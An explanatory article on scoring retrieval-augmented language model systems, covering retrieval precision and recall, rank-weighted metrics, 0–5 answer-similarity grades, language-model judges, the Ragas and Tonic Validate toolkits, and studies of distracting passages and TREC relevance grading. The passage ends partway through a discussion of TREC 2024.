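# Scoring retrieval-augmented language model systems: retrieval precision, answer similarity and grades from 0 to 5

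## What is there to score in a retrieval-augmented system?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program retrieves passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. The term dates from 2020. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its training data, such as a company's own files or this week's news. A model's own knowledge stays fixed after training, but the document collection can change every day without any retraining.

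A retrieval-augmented system can give a poor answer because the search returned the wrong passages or because the model ignored the right ones. The user can't tell which from the answer, so evaluators score the parts of the system as well as the result. They commonly calculate the share of retrieved passages that are relevant and measure how closely the answer matches one prepared in advance. They often have a second language model do the grading, on a short scale such as 0 to 5.

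### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, because a whole manual is too long to search and quote as one unit. The simplest splitter cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), with some overlap between neighbouring passages. Tang and colleagues note that this is fast and predictable but cuts text off mid-thought. A rule may end up in one passage and its exception in the next. Other splitters have a language model choose where to cut, which usually requires an extra pass over the whole collection.

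Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The same model embeds the question, and the retriever returns the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Some systems use keyword matching instead, or combine the two. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which BM25, a decades-old keyword method, beat three popular embedding-based retrievers.

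The program then builds a prompt out of the question, the retrieved passages and some instructions, and the language model writes its answer.

In that fixed version, a designer sets the order of the steps. In agentic systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. The stages stay the same, but scoring them is harder. If an agent searches five times, the evaluator has to decide which of the results count as "retrieved". If it never searches, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

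Each extra step can also lose information. Many systems rewrite a question before searching, or route it to one of several search strategies. Tang and colleagues observe that a bad decision at that point shows up only as a weaker answer, which doesn't reveal where the loss occurred.

### Four objects to compare

For each test question, an evaluator can have up to four items to work with: the question, the retrieved passages, the system's answer, and a reference answer that the evaluator wrote or approved in advance. The logs of *ragR* (2026), an evaluation package for the R programming language, contain exactly these four. Every score discussed here compares some of them with others. The survey *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines its evaluation targets as pairs. For example, it defines "correctness" as a comparison between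 the response and a sample response.

Comparing the passages with the question tests retrieval. Comparing the answer with the passages tests generation, by showing whether the model used the material in its prompt and kept to it. Comparing the answer with the question shows whether the answer is on topic. Comparing the answer with the reference answer tests the whole system, since a fault at any step can make the two answers less similar.

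Only some of these comparisons need a reference answer. In the toolkit *Tonic Validate*, answer similarity is the only metric that does, as its package page states. But *ragR* also calculates context recall, a retrieval metric that needs a reference answer because it checks whether the retrieved passages contain enough to support that answer.

Reference answers take human labour, and they don't exist for questions that real users type into a live system. Tonic Validate's documentation, *RAG metrics reference*, therefore rules out answer similarity for monitoring a system in production. Monitoring live traffic has to rely on scores that need no reference answer.

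### Ragas and Tonic Validate

Much of the vocabulary comes from two toolkits from the autumn of 2023. In September, *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed three scores for developers who have no reference answers. Each score relies mainly on a language model.

The first score, faithfulness, is the share of statements in the answer that the passages support. The model breaks the answer into short statements and judges, yes or no, whether the passages support each one. For answer relevance, the model reads only the answer and writes several questions that the answer might address, and an embedding model measures how close those are to the real question. Context relevance is the share of sentences in the retrieved text that the model picks out as crucial for answering.

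Es and colleagues checked the scores on questions about 50 recent Wikipedia pages. For each question, human assessors chose the better of two texts, and the researchers counted how often that text also got the higher automatic score. The two agreed 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. In the faithfulness test, one answer in each pair came from ChatGPT working without any passages, so the difference between the answers was often large and easier to detect than the difference between a good answer and a slightly better one.

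Tonic Validate followed on 1 November 2023. In *Introducing Tonic Validate*, Ferrara (2023) explained that the data company Tonic.ai had built a chatbot over its internal documents and had found no tools for tuning it. The company wrote a set of questions with reference answers, scored the system on them, changed something, and scored it again, so reference answers were again central to scoring. The toolkit measured retrieval precision, a proportion between 0 and 1, and answer similarity, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for both.

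A language model instructed to score a passage or an answer is called a judge. Ferrara defended using one by saying that research had found such judges almost as good as human evaluators, though the post cites no study.

Neither toolkit is fully maintained today. Tonic Validate's last release on PyPI, the index from which Python users install packages, was on 14 November 2024. *Is TonicAI/tonic_validate still actively maintained?* (2026), from the tracker beam, dates the last change to its code to 10 July 2025 and concludes that it is not actively maintained. The package's default judge is still GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models surpassed long ago. The package is best treated as a historical reference with clear definitions.

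Ragas is a less clear case. Snyk's *ragas*, a health report on the package, shows four releases in six weeks, ending with version 0.4.3 on 13 January 2026, and rates maintenance as healthy, but that rating dates from around March. In November 2026 the package's own page, Vibrant Labs' *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations*, still listed 0.4.3 as current, and DEV.co's *ragas* gives 24 February as the date of the repository's last update. The founders seem to have moved on to other work. Their company's profile, Y Combinator's *Vibrant Labs*, now describes that work as evaluations and environments for training agents, and their investor Heavybit presents it as the natural continuation of Ragas. The package installs and many people use it, but a user who finds a bug may wait a while for a fix.

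### One question, five scores

*Tonic Validate Evaluators*, a notebook from the makers of the widely used RAG framework LlamaIndex, computes all five of Tonic Validate's main scores on a single item small enough to check by hand.

The question is what makes Sam Altman a good founder. The retriever returns two passages. One describes him as a good founder and very smart, and the other credits his "great force of will". The system answers that he is a good founder because he is smart. The evaluator's reference answer includes both his intelligence and his force of will, so the system's answer contains only one of the two expected qualities.

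| Score | What the judge compares | Part tested | Needs a reference? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision | each passage with the question | retrieval | no | 1.0 |
| Answer similarity | system answer with reference answer | whole system | yes | 4.0 (of 5) |
| Answer consistency | system answer with passages | generation | no | 1.0 |
| Augmentation precision | system answer with the relevant passages | generation | no | 0.5 |
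| Augmentation accuracy | system answer with all passages | generation | no | 0.5 |

**Retrieval precision** is 1.0 because the judge classified both passages as relevant. "Relevant" is somewhat ambiguous even in this example. The notebook introduces the item by describing one of the two passages as having the correct answer, then explains the score by describing both as relevant. Each passage contains half of the reference answer, so the score would have been 0 if the judge had counted only passages with the complete answer as relevant.

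**Answer consistency** is Tonic Validate's name for what Ragas calls faithfulness, and the procedure is nearly the same. The judge lists the main points of the answer and checks each against the passages. This answer makes one point, that Altman is smart, and a passage supports it, so the score is one out of one. The metric detects claims that the passages don't support, but it doesn't detect omissions or errors repeated from the passages.

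**Augmentation precision** is 0.5 here because the answer includes material from only one of the two relevant passages. **Augmentation accuracy** is the share of all retrieved passages, relevant or not, from which some material appears in the answer. The two scores are equal here only because the retriever returned no irrelevant passages. When it does return some, a model that rightly ignores them gets a lower augmentation accuracy, but its augmentation precision is unaffected. The *RAG metrics reference* recommends maximising augmentation accuracy when retrieval precision is very high and augmentation precision when it is not.

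Ferrara's launch post describes augmentation precision as whether the relevant passages get into the prompt, but the later documentation describes it as whether they get into the answer. Under the older definition, a system that puts everything it retrieves into the prompt would always score 1.0, even on the Altman item.

**Answer similarity** is 4.0. The answer contains only one of two facts, so a grade below 5 makes sense, but somebody counting facts might give it 2.5. The scale doesn't determine which grade is right, because it is ordinal, meaning that its grades have an order but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. The judge is also inconsistent. When LlamaIndex scores the identical item again later in the same notebook, the similarity is 3.0, while the other four scores stay the same.

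Together, the numbers show that the retriever found what was needed and the model made nothing up but left out a relevant passage. The prompt or the model needs to change, and work on the search would be wasted.

Suppose the retriever had returned a passage about Altman's birthplace instead of the one about force of will, and the answer had stayed the same. Similarity would still be about 4. Retrieval precision would drop to 0.5, and augmentation precision would rise to 1.0 because the model used the only relevant passage it had. The retriever would now be at fault, but a developer who looked only at similarity could not tell the two cases apart.

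If the retriever had instead returned only the "smart" passage, all four scores that need no reference would be a perfect 1.0. The answer would still lack half its content, and only comparing it with the reference answer would reveal this.

In a third variant, the model gets only the "smart" passage but names both qualities, drawing the second from its training. Similarity is 5 because the answer is right, but consistency is 0.5 because the documents support only half of it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the use; a law firm would probably consider it one.

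The page for *Tonic Validate* contains a starker case, perhaps by accident. In its sample output, the question is about the capital of Spain, the reference answer is Madrid, and the system answers Paris, based on a passage about the capital of France. Answer consistency and augmentation accuracy are both 1.0. These scores are correct by their own definitions, because the answer comes from the passage and the passage appears in the answer, and neither calculation uses the question or the reference answer.

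The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rightly recommends scoring the retriever and generator separately as well as together. If the retriever finds most of the relevant material but faithfulness is low, the passages may be poorly ordered, or the model may disregard even a perfectly ordered list. The book's rule of thumb for this pattern addresses only the first cause. It recommends improving the re-ranking, the step that reorders passages before they reach the model.

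The notebook ends with a larger run, in which LlamaIndex scores a default RAG system on 276 questions about a survey paper. The mean similarity is 2.26, and the most common grade is 0. The notebook's explanation is that the default settings were untuned. But the single-item call passes its inputs in the order question, system answer, passages, reference answer, while the large run passes questions, passages, reference answers, system answers. If the function takes its inputs by position, the judge graded the passages as if they were answers and used the system's own answers as the reference, so the 2.26 would not measure the quality of the system.

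### Measuring agreement with human assessors

A judge's scores are useful to the extent that they match the scores human assessors would give. Item-level agreement means that the judge and a person give the same grade to a single passage or answer. System-level agreement means that their average grades put the same system ahead. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. If it grades every answer exactly one point too high, it never matches the human grade but still puts all the systems in the right order. A judge that is right on nearly every item can still reverse two systems whose true averages are almost equal.

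For categories such as relevant and irrelevant, the usual item-level measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human assessor each label ten passages, and each calls eight relevant and two irrelevant. They agree on eight of the ten, so observed agreement is 0.8. Two raters labelling at random in those proportions would both say "relevant" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "irrelevant" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each rater had split the labels five and five, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same eight agreements would give a kappa of 0.6.

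Correcting for chance agreement can change how a published figure looks. Es and colleagues reported that their two human annotators agreed on faithfulness in around 95% of cases, but kappa can't be calculated from that rate alone. If the annotators' choices fell evenly between the two answers on offer, kappa is 0.9. If each annotator chose the answer written with the passages 95% of the time, which is plausible because the other was written without them, chance agreement is already 0.905 and kappa is only about 0.47.

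Unweighted kappa also ignores the order of the grades. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge's grade of 4 gets the same penalty as a grade of 0 when the human assessor gave a 5.

At the system level, the usual measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose human assessors rank four systems A, B, C, D, and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on the order of B and C. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of swapped pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

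If there are no ties, each pair is either in the same order in both rankings or swapped, so the share of swapped pairs is (1 − tau) / 2. Here that is (1 − 0.67) / 2, or one pair in six. A tau of 0.9 means that the judge orders one pair in twenty wrongly, and a tau of 0.6 means one in five.

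## What does retrieval precision measure, and what does it miss?

Retrieval precision measures how much of the returned material is relevant to the question. It doesn't measure how much useful material the retriever failed to return, and in its basic form it doesn't depend on the order of the results.

### Precision is cheap, recall is not

Most retrievers return a fixed number of passages, k, so evaluators usually calculate precision at k:

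precision@k = (relevant passages among the first k) / k

If a retriever returns four passages and the first and third are relevant, precision@4 is 2/4, or 0.50. Precision@1 is 1.0 and precision@3 is 0.67, so the number means little without its k. The highest possible score also varies from question to question. If only two passages in the whole collection are relevant, no retriever can score above 0.20 at k = 10.

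Recall has the same numerator and a different denominator:

recall@k = (relevant passages among the first k) / (relevant passages in the whole collection)

If the collection contains five relevant passages, the retriever above has a recall of 0.40. Raising k can never lower recall, but it usually lowers precision because the added passages rank lower.

Measuring recall requires a judgment on every passage in the collection, whereas precision requires only k judgments per question. According to Tonic Validate's *RAG metrics reference*, recall is hard to calculate because an evaluator can't know all the relevant passages for a question unless those passages have already been identified. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) used 2,889 test questions to search a Wikipedia collection of about 21 million passages. Labeling every passage for every question would take 61 billion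 judgments. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used a small biomedical collection and 250 questions, which would still take 11 million judgments.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. In *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*, Song, Fang and colleagues (2026) retrieved a large pool of candidates for each question and marked a candidate as relevant if it contained the correct answer word for word. Recall is then measured only within the pool, so anything the initial search missed doesn't count. In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) point out that a passage can help a model without containing the answer, and that tasks such as checking whether a claim is true have no answer text to look for. Matching can also mark an irrelevant passage as relevant, because a passage can contain an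 answer such as "1912" for reasons unrelated to the question.

*ragR* calculates context recall using a reference answer instead of the count. The survey *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems* (2025) found seven ways to decide which passages are relevant. Every formula below uses that decision as input, whether or not it is reliable.

### One name, several formulas

Plain precision is the same whether the relevant passages come first or last. Rank-weighted context precision rewards a retriever for putting them near the top. *ragR*, which reimplements four Ragas metrics, calculates it by taking the precision at each position that has a relevant passage and averaging those values:

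context precision = (sum of precision@i over every position i with a relevant passage) / (number of relevant passages retrieved)

If the first and third of four passages are relevant, precision is 1.0 at position 1 and 0.67 at position 3, so the score is their average, 0.83. If the second and fourth are relevant instead, precision is 0.5 at both positions and the score is 0.50.

A variant divides the same sum by k, the number of passages retrieved, and gives 0.42 and 0.25. This is equivalent to multiplying the rank-weighted score by plain precision (0.83 × 0.50 = 0.42), so the result mixes ranking quality with the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and it can't reach 1.0 unless all of them are.

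| Score for four retrieved passages | 1st and 3rd relevant | 2nd and 4th relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank-weighted, divided by relevant passages | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Rank-weighted, divided by k | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| nDCG | 0.92 | 0.65 |

In the version that divides by the number of relevant passages retrieved, passages below the last relevant one don't affect the score, as *ragR*'s documentation acknowledges. A retriever that returns one relevant passage followed by nine irrelevant ones gets a perfect 1.0, although its plain precision is 0.10. Relevant passages that the retriever fails to find don't lower the score either. Average precision, the older search metric behind this formula, normally divides by the number of relevant passages in the whole collection. If there are five, the 0.83 in the table becomes 0.33. The mean of average precision over many questions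 is called mean average precision, or MAP.

nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, dates from 2002 and is the usual choice when passages have grades of relevance instead of a yes or no. Each grade counts for less the further down the list it appears, and the total is then compared with the best total possible:

DCG@k = sum over positions i from 1 to k of grade(i) / log2(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

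In the yes-or-no example, a relevant passage contributes 1 at position 1, 0.63 at position 2, 0.5 at position 3 and 0.43 at position 4. The first ordering has a DCG of 1.5. The best ordering has a DCG of 1.63, so the first ordering's normalized DCG is 1.5 / 1.63, or 0.92.

Grades matter when some passages are much better than others. Suppose four passages are graded from 0 to 3, and the first has grade 3, the third has grade 1 and the other two have 0. nDCG is 0.96. If the grade 3 and the grade 1 change places, nDCG falls to 0.69, while both versions of precision don't change. Many programs use 2^grade − 1 in place of the grade, which makes the best passages count for more, and with that formula the second ordering gets 0.59. So nDCG, like precision, is one name for more than one formula. The score also depends on which passages go into the "best possible order". If the evaluator graded only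 the retrieved ones, missed passages don't lower nDCG either.

The meaning of a published precision score depends on the formula used. Bal and Puhan used DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, and describe its contextual precision as the plain fraction of retrieved passages that are relevant. *ragR* uses almost the same name for the rank-weighted formula. Bal and Puhan compared five retrieval strategies. The one with the lowest precision, 0.671, has a language model rephrase the question three times, searches with each version, and ranks passages by how many versions found them. Ties are common with only three versions and are broken by document number, so much of the final order is arbitrary. If the score is a plain fraction, this strategy retrieved a larger share of irrelevant passages than the others. If the toolkit weights by rank, the passages may have been nearly as good but badly ordered,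 which is much easier to fix. Anyone comparing precision scores from two toolkits needs the formula from the installed version of each.

### How passage length changes the scores

All these formulas count passages, and someone has to choose how long a passage is. In 24 sentences of retrieved text, for example, only sentences 1, 2 and 13 might matter. The cuts between passages can move while the text and its order stay the same.

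| Sentences per passage | Passages | Relevant passages | Plain precision | Rank-weighted precision | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1st, 2nd | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 4 | 1st, 3rd | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 8 | 1st, 5th | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.125 |

The language model would read the same words in each case, but plain precision ranges from 0.25 to 1.00. Long passages have an advantage because a whole passage counts as relevant if it contains one useful sentence. Recall also changes, because the number of relevant passages in the collection depends on how the text is divided.

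The last column is Ragas's sentence-level context relevance, which is 3/24 in every row. Because it counts sentences, the score doesn't depend on where the text is split into passages. It still depends on how much text is retrieved, since ten long passages bring in more surplus sentences than ten short ones, but arguably the score should detect that. Its weak point is the selection of relevant sentences. Es and colleagues noted that ChatGPT often struggled to select the crucial ones, especially from long texts. A low score is also hard to interpret, because three sentences out of 24 might be everything the answer requires, or half of it.

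Overlap between passages also distorts retrieval precision. The sample settings in *ragR* repeat 30% of each passage in the next one. A useful sentence in the repeated part makes both passages relevant, so the retriever gets credit twice for one fact.

An evaluator can compare precision between two retrievers that use the same passages and the same k, but figures from different studies may not be comparable. Cuconasu and colleagues used passages of 100 words and Bal and Puhan used passages of up to 512 tokens, so a precision of 0.8 in one set-up is not equivalent to 0.8 in the other.

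### Irrelevant passages are not equally harmful

Precision counts all irrelevant passages equally. Cuconasu and colleagues tested whether different kinds of irrelevant passage affect language models' answers differently. They took 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, gave the model the passage known to contain the answer, and added irrelevant passages of two kinds. Distracting passages were ranked highly by the retriever but didn't contain the answer, such as a passage about Joséphine's horse when the question is about the colour of Napoleon's horse. Random passages came from anywhere in Wikipedia. They counted a response as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers.

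Given only the right passage, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) answered 56% of questions correctly. Adding one distracting passage reduced accuracy to 43%, and adding ten reduced it to 37%. Adding ten random passages instead left it at 56%. Precision was 0.09 in both ten-passage conditions, since one passage in eleven was relevant, but accuracy differed by 19 points. In these prompts, the right passage came last, next to the question. When it was placed elsewhere, random passages did lower Llama 2's accuracy.

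A better retriever doesn't necessarily help with this. When Cuconasu and colleagues took distracting passages from a retriever trained specifically to reject near misses, a single passage lowered accuracy to 41%, slightly worse than before. The passages that fool a good retriever are presumably also the most likely to fool the model.

The study became well known for the surprising finding that random passages raised accuracy in some conditions. Llama 2 gained about two points with 14 random passages, and MPT went from 21% to 29%. The paper suggested that filling the prompt with noise might be a good strategy, which would make low precision an advantage.

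The apparent benefit of adding random passages has not held up. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced the original figures and then read the models' outputs. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and allowed a refusal code, and outputs were cut off after 15 tokens. Many answers marked wrong were refusals or sentences that stopped before reaching the answer. The newer Llama 3 got only 15% right when given only the correct passage, because 74% of its outputs were placeholder text copied from the instructions. Adding random passages happened to make such failures rarer, which looked like an improvement.

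With a clearer prompt and room for 100 tokens, five models answered between 81% and 87% of questions correctly from the right passage alone. Adding fourteen random passages cut retrieval precision from 1.0 to 0.07 but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. One model, Qwen 2.5, still gained about two points from the random passages under an alternative prompt, but the others didn't.

Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the harm from distracting passages, but only with the original prompt and the two older models. Their improved set-up covered random passages, which leaves open how much of the 13-point drop from a single distractor came from the same flaws in the prompt. Later work suggests that the effect is real but smaller. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, measured how distracting a passage is by giving it to a model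 alone with the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model attempts an answer when it should decline:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines to answer, given only this passage)

They then gave six models one relevant passage with four distractors, either all weak (an effect below 0.2) or all hard (above 0.8). Precision is 0.20 in both cases, and MAP and nDCG don't distinguish them either. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the hard distractors. Llama 70B, the largest model tested, fell from 90.3% to 83.5%, so size did not remove the problem, at least among models of that generation.

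### Precision can rise while answers get worse

A retriever can nearly always improve its precision by returning fewer passages. Song and colleagues compared four methods that decide where to cut off the list of passages for each question, so their results test fairly directly whether a stricter cut-off leads to better answers. The table gives percentages for WebQuestions, where one fact is usually enough, and MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several.

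| Cut-off method | WebQuestions: precision | recall | correct answers | MuSiQue: precision | recall | correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-k | 54.7 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 48.4 | 71.3 | 47.6 |
| Self-Route | 58.4 | 22.1 | 76.9 | 50.1 | 85.0 | 48.6 |
| Surprise | 52.9 | 65.4 | 79.7 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 41.9 |
| TAA-k | 50.6 | 94.4 | 79.7 | 51.0 | 95.1 | 46.7 |

On WebQuestions, methods with higher retrieval precision gave worse answers, apart from a tie at the top of the table. On MuSiQue, the most precise method gave the worst answers by a clear margin. Recall doesn't reliably predict answer quality either. Self-Route found only 22% of the relevant passages on WebQuestions but lost less than three points of accuracy, probably because one passage with the answer is as good as five. On MuSiQue, the method with the highest recall ranked third for answer quality.

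These differences are small, and the MuSiQue percentages are all exact multiples of 1/105. If the test set had 105 questions, the best method answered only seven more correctly than the worst. On a third dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the least precise method also gave the least accurate answers, with 47% correct against 56% to 59% for the others. The results still show that raising precision by a few points by returning less text does not necessarily improve the answers.

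Bal and Puhan kept k at ten for every strategy and found a similar pattern. A strategy that picks passages unlike one another had slightly higher precision than ordinary vector search (0.824 against 0.809) but much lower recall (0.775 against 0.887). Its answers also scored lower on relevance to the question (0.658 against 0.695), although the confidence intervals overlap. Across all five strategies, precision ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, while answer relevance ranged only from 0.66 to 0.70. These results are weak evidence about correctness, since a relevant answer can still be wrong.

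Neither precision nor recall directly measures whether the retrieved text gives the model enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this with a single yes-or-no label for all the retrieved text. The text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. The definition requires no reference answer.

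One of their examples shows why labels on separate passages can't replace a judgment of whether the retrieved text as a whole is sufficient. The question is which country Ali lives in, and the retrieved text states that Ali lives in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient with a second sentence saying that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, but a judge who sees that sentence alone could easily mark it as irrelevant. The Altman example is the opposite case, where a single relevant passage gave a precision of 1.0 although half the answer was missing.

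Joren and colleagues tested automatic labelling on 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, was right in 93% of them. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer, which costs almost nothing, was still right in 81%.

They then divided the questions in three datasets by this label and compared the answers of several models from 2024. The models did better with sufficient text, but they still answered a fair number of those questions wrongly, more often than they declined to answer. Better retrieval can't fix those errors. With insufficient text, the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Often they knew the answer from training. Some questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes the text supplied a step the model lacked and the model supplied the rest.

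Retrieval also made the models decline fewer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages but only 19% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% without passages and 52% with them. So passages that look relevant but don't contain enough information to answer the question can be worse than none in any application where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

### Scoring passages by their effect on the answer

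If retrieved passages are meant to help a model answer, an evaluator can measure that help directly instead of judging relevance. Salemi and Zamani's eRAG method gives each retrieved passage to the answering model on its own, scores the resulting answer against the correct one, and uses that score as the passage's label. The evaluator can then use these labels to compute precision, nDCG or any other retrieval metric.

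The eRAG study tested how well each kind of label predicted the quality of the answers the model wrote with all 50 passages available. For Google questions with keyword retrieval, precision calculated from eRAG labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.53 with answer quality. Labels based on whether the passage contained the answer gave 0.35, the benchmark's own human labels gave 0.16, and labels from a language model judge gave 0.03.

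The last two figures are weaker evidence against ordinary relevance labels than they appear. The human labels applied to whole documents, so every 100-word passage of a relevant Wikipedia article counted as relevant. The judge was Mistral 7B, a small and now old model. The answering model was even smaller, with 60 million parameters, and what helped it may differ from what helps a current system.

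eRAG's tau was highest, at 0.59, on HotpotQA, which contains many questions that require two passages together. eRAG might be expected to fail on these questions, since neither passage would produce the right answer alone. Perhaps such a small model rarely managed to combine passages.

Trappolini and colleagues later tested eRAG with larger models, and it did badly. Their own method labels a passage with a utility between −1 and 1. The size is the probability that the model attempts an answer from that passage alone. The sign is positive if the passage is relevant and negative if it isn't, so a hard distractor gets a value close to −1. The score for a whole set of passages, called UDCG, combines these values:

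UDCG = s((sum of positive utilities + γ × sum of negative utilities) / k), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and γ = 1/3

In the earlier example of four passages, the relevant ones in first and third place have utilities of 0.9 and 0.6. UDCG is 0.57 if the other two have utilities of −0.8 and −0.1, and 0.59 if both have −0.1, while every score in the earlier table stays the same. The function s limits UDCG to the range from 0.42 to 0.73, so it is suitable for ranking sets of passages but awkward to read as a grade.

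To compare the metrics, Trappolini and colleagues built ten sets of five passages for each question and had a model answer from each set. They then measured how closely each metric's ranking of the sets matched a ranking by the model's answers, with correct answers first, refusals next and wrong answers last. They repeated this for six models and five datasets. Averaged over the thirty combinations, the rank correlation was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for plain precision and 0.64 for UDCG. UDCG's average gain over nDCG is therefore 0.10, or about 18%, although the paper's text gives it as 36%. eRAG came last in all thirty combinations, and in several its correlation was close to zero or negative.

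Different labeling methods probably explain some of the contrast with the earlier eRAG result. Salemi and Zamani scored short answers by exact match, while the later test used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and is a poor guide to whether a short answer is right. eRAG also gives a harmless passage and a misleading one the same label if neither produces the right answer.

The correlations for precision also overstate the relationship somewhat, because the study's rules created part of the agreement. An answer could count as correct only if at least one of the five passages was relevant. Half of the sets had no relevant passages, so their precision was zero and their answers could not count as correct.

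The comparison between plain precision and the rank-weighted metrics is less affected, because all of them are zero for those sets. Plain precision did better than nDCG, MAP and reciprocal rank (1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage) in all thirty combinations. Those metrics are designed for a person who reads from the top and may stop early, whereas a language model receives all the passages at once. Position still has some effect. In a controlled test, Qwen 7B used a relevant passage least well when it was in the middle. But when Trappolini and colleagues added learned weights for each position to UDCG, the correlations hardly changed.

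Even with perfect relevance labels, choosing passages by relevance alone can produce more wrong answers than choosing them by utility. When an ideal selector chose the five best passages out of 25 by relevance, Llama 70B answered 78.4% of questions correctly and 9.5% wrongly, and declined the rest. When the selector used utility instead, the model answered 80.2% correctly and 3.0% wrongly. Most of the benefit came from excluding passages that lead the model to answer when it shouldn't.

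Utilities are specific to one answering model, so an evaluator has to recalculate them when that model changes. They also require the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, which many commercial services don't provide. Without those probabilities, plain precision at a fixed k and a fixed passage length is the better default for a system that puts all its passages into one prompt. It is preferably reported with a sufficiency label. Rank-weighted scores are more useful for tuning the retriever, for instance when a developer is deciding how many of the ranked passages to keep.

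## Can a language model judge which passages are relevant?

In most toolkits, a language model assigns the relevance labels used to calculate retrieval precision. Individual labels often differ from the ones human assessors would give, but averages over many passages and questions usually rank retrieval systems in nearly the right order, unless the same model also helped to choose the passages.

### How a judge labels a passage

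The simplest method is Tonic Validate's, in which the judge answers yes or no to whether a passage is relevant. One of Ragas's precision metrics also shows the judge the reference answer. The judge then decides whether the passage is useful for deriving that answer, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saad, Borrelli and colleagues, 2026). The two methods can give different results. For example, a passage about Sam Altman's career is arguably relevant to what makes him a good founder, but it may not help derive an answer about intelligence and force of will.

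Graded labels come mostly from research on search engines. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) provides an open-source copy of a grading method from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which has used language models for most of its offline evaluation since late 2022. UMBRELA gives the judge one question and one passage, and prompts it to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is before giving a single grade from 0 to 3.

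The grades are those used at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference. Each year the US standards agency NIST gives research teams one set of questions and one collection to search, and its trained assessors grade what the teams' systems find. In 2025, TREC's track for retrieval-augmented generation replaced short questions with requests several sentences long and changed the grading scale. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that GPT-4.1 models split each request into at most ten parts, which people then checked and edited. A passage's grade depends on how many of these parts it covers.

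| Grade | UMBRELA | TREC 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing to do with the question | unrelated |
| 1 | related, but doesn't answer it | related, but covers no specific part |
| 2 | has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other text | covers one part |
| 3 | is dedicated to the question and has the exact answer | covers two or three parts |
| 4 | (not used) | covers four or more parts |

Evaluators usually calculate precision from UMBRELA's grades by counting passages graded 2 or higher as relevant. The difference between 1 and 2 therefore matters most, but it is subtle because a passage on the right topic often contains something that resembles an answer.

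Grades are more concrete when they depend on how many parts of a request a passage covers. One request in 2025 was about the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side. A passage describing sport as a mirror of society got a 2, and a passage that covered college scholarships, racial integration and big business got a 4. But the judge's prompt includes a rule, missing from the published description of the human scale, to subtract one grade if a passage contains some irrelevant material and two if it contains a lot. The passage with the 2 includes an advertisement for an essay-writing service, so a judge that followed the prompt exactly would give it a 1, and it would no longer count as relevant. Differences like this in their instructions probably cause some of the disagreements between judges and people.

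### The dispute over TREC 2024

At TREC 2024, 19 teams submitted results from 77 retrieval systems. Human assessors graded about 330 passages for each of 27 questions without help from a model. UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, graded the same passages. It also graded passages for the other 274 questions, which shows the wider coverage that makes model judges attractive. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) then scored every system on the 27 questions twice, once with the human labels and once with UMBRELA's.

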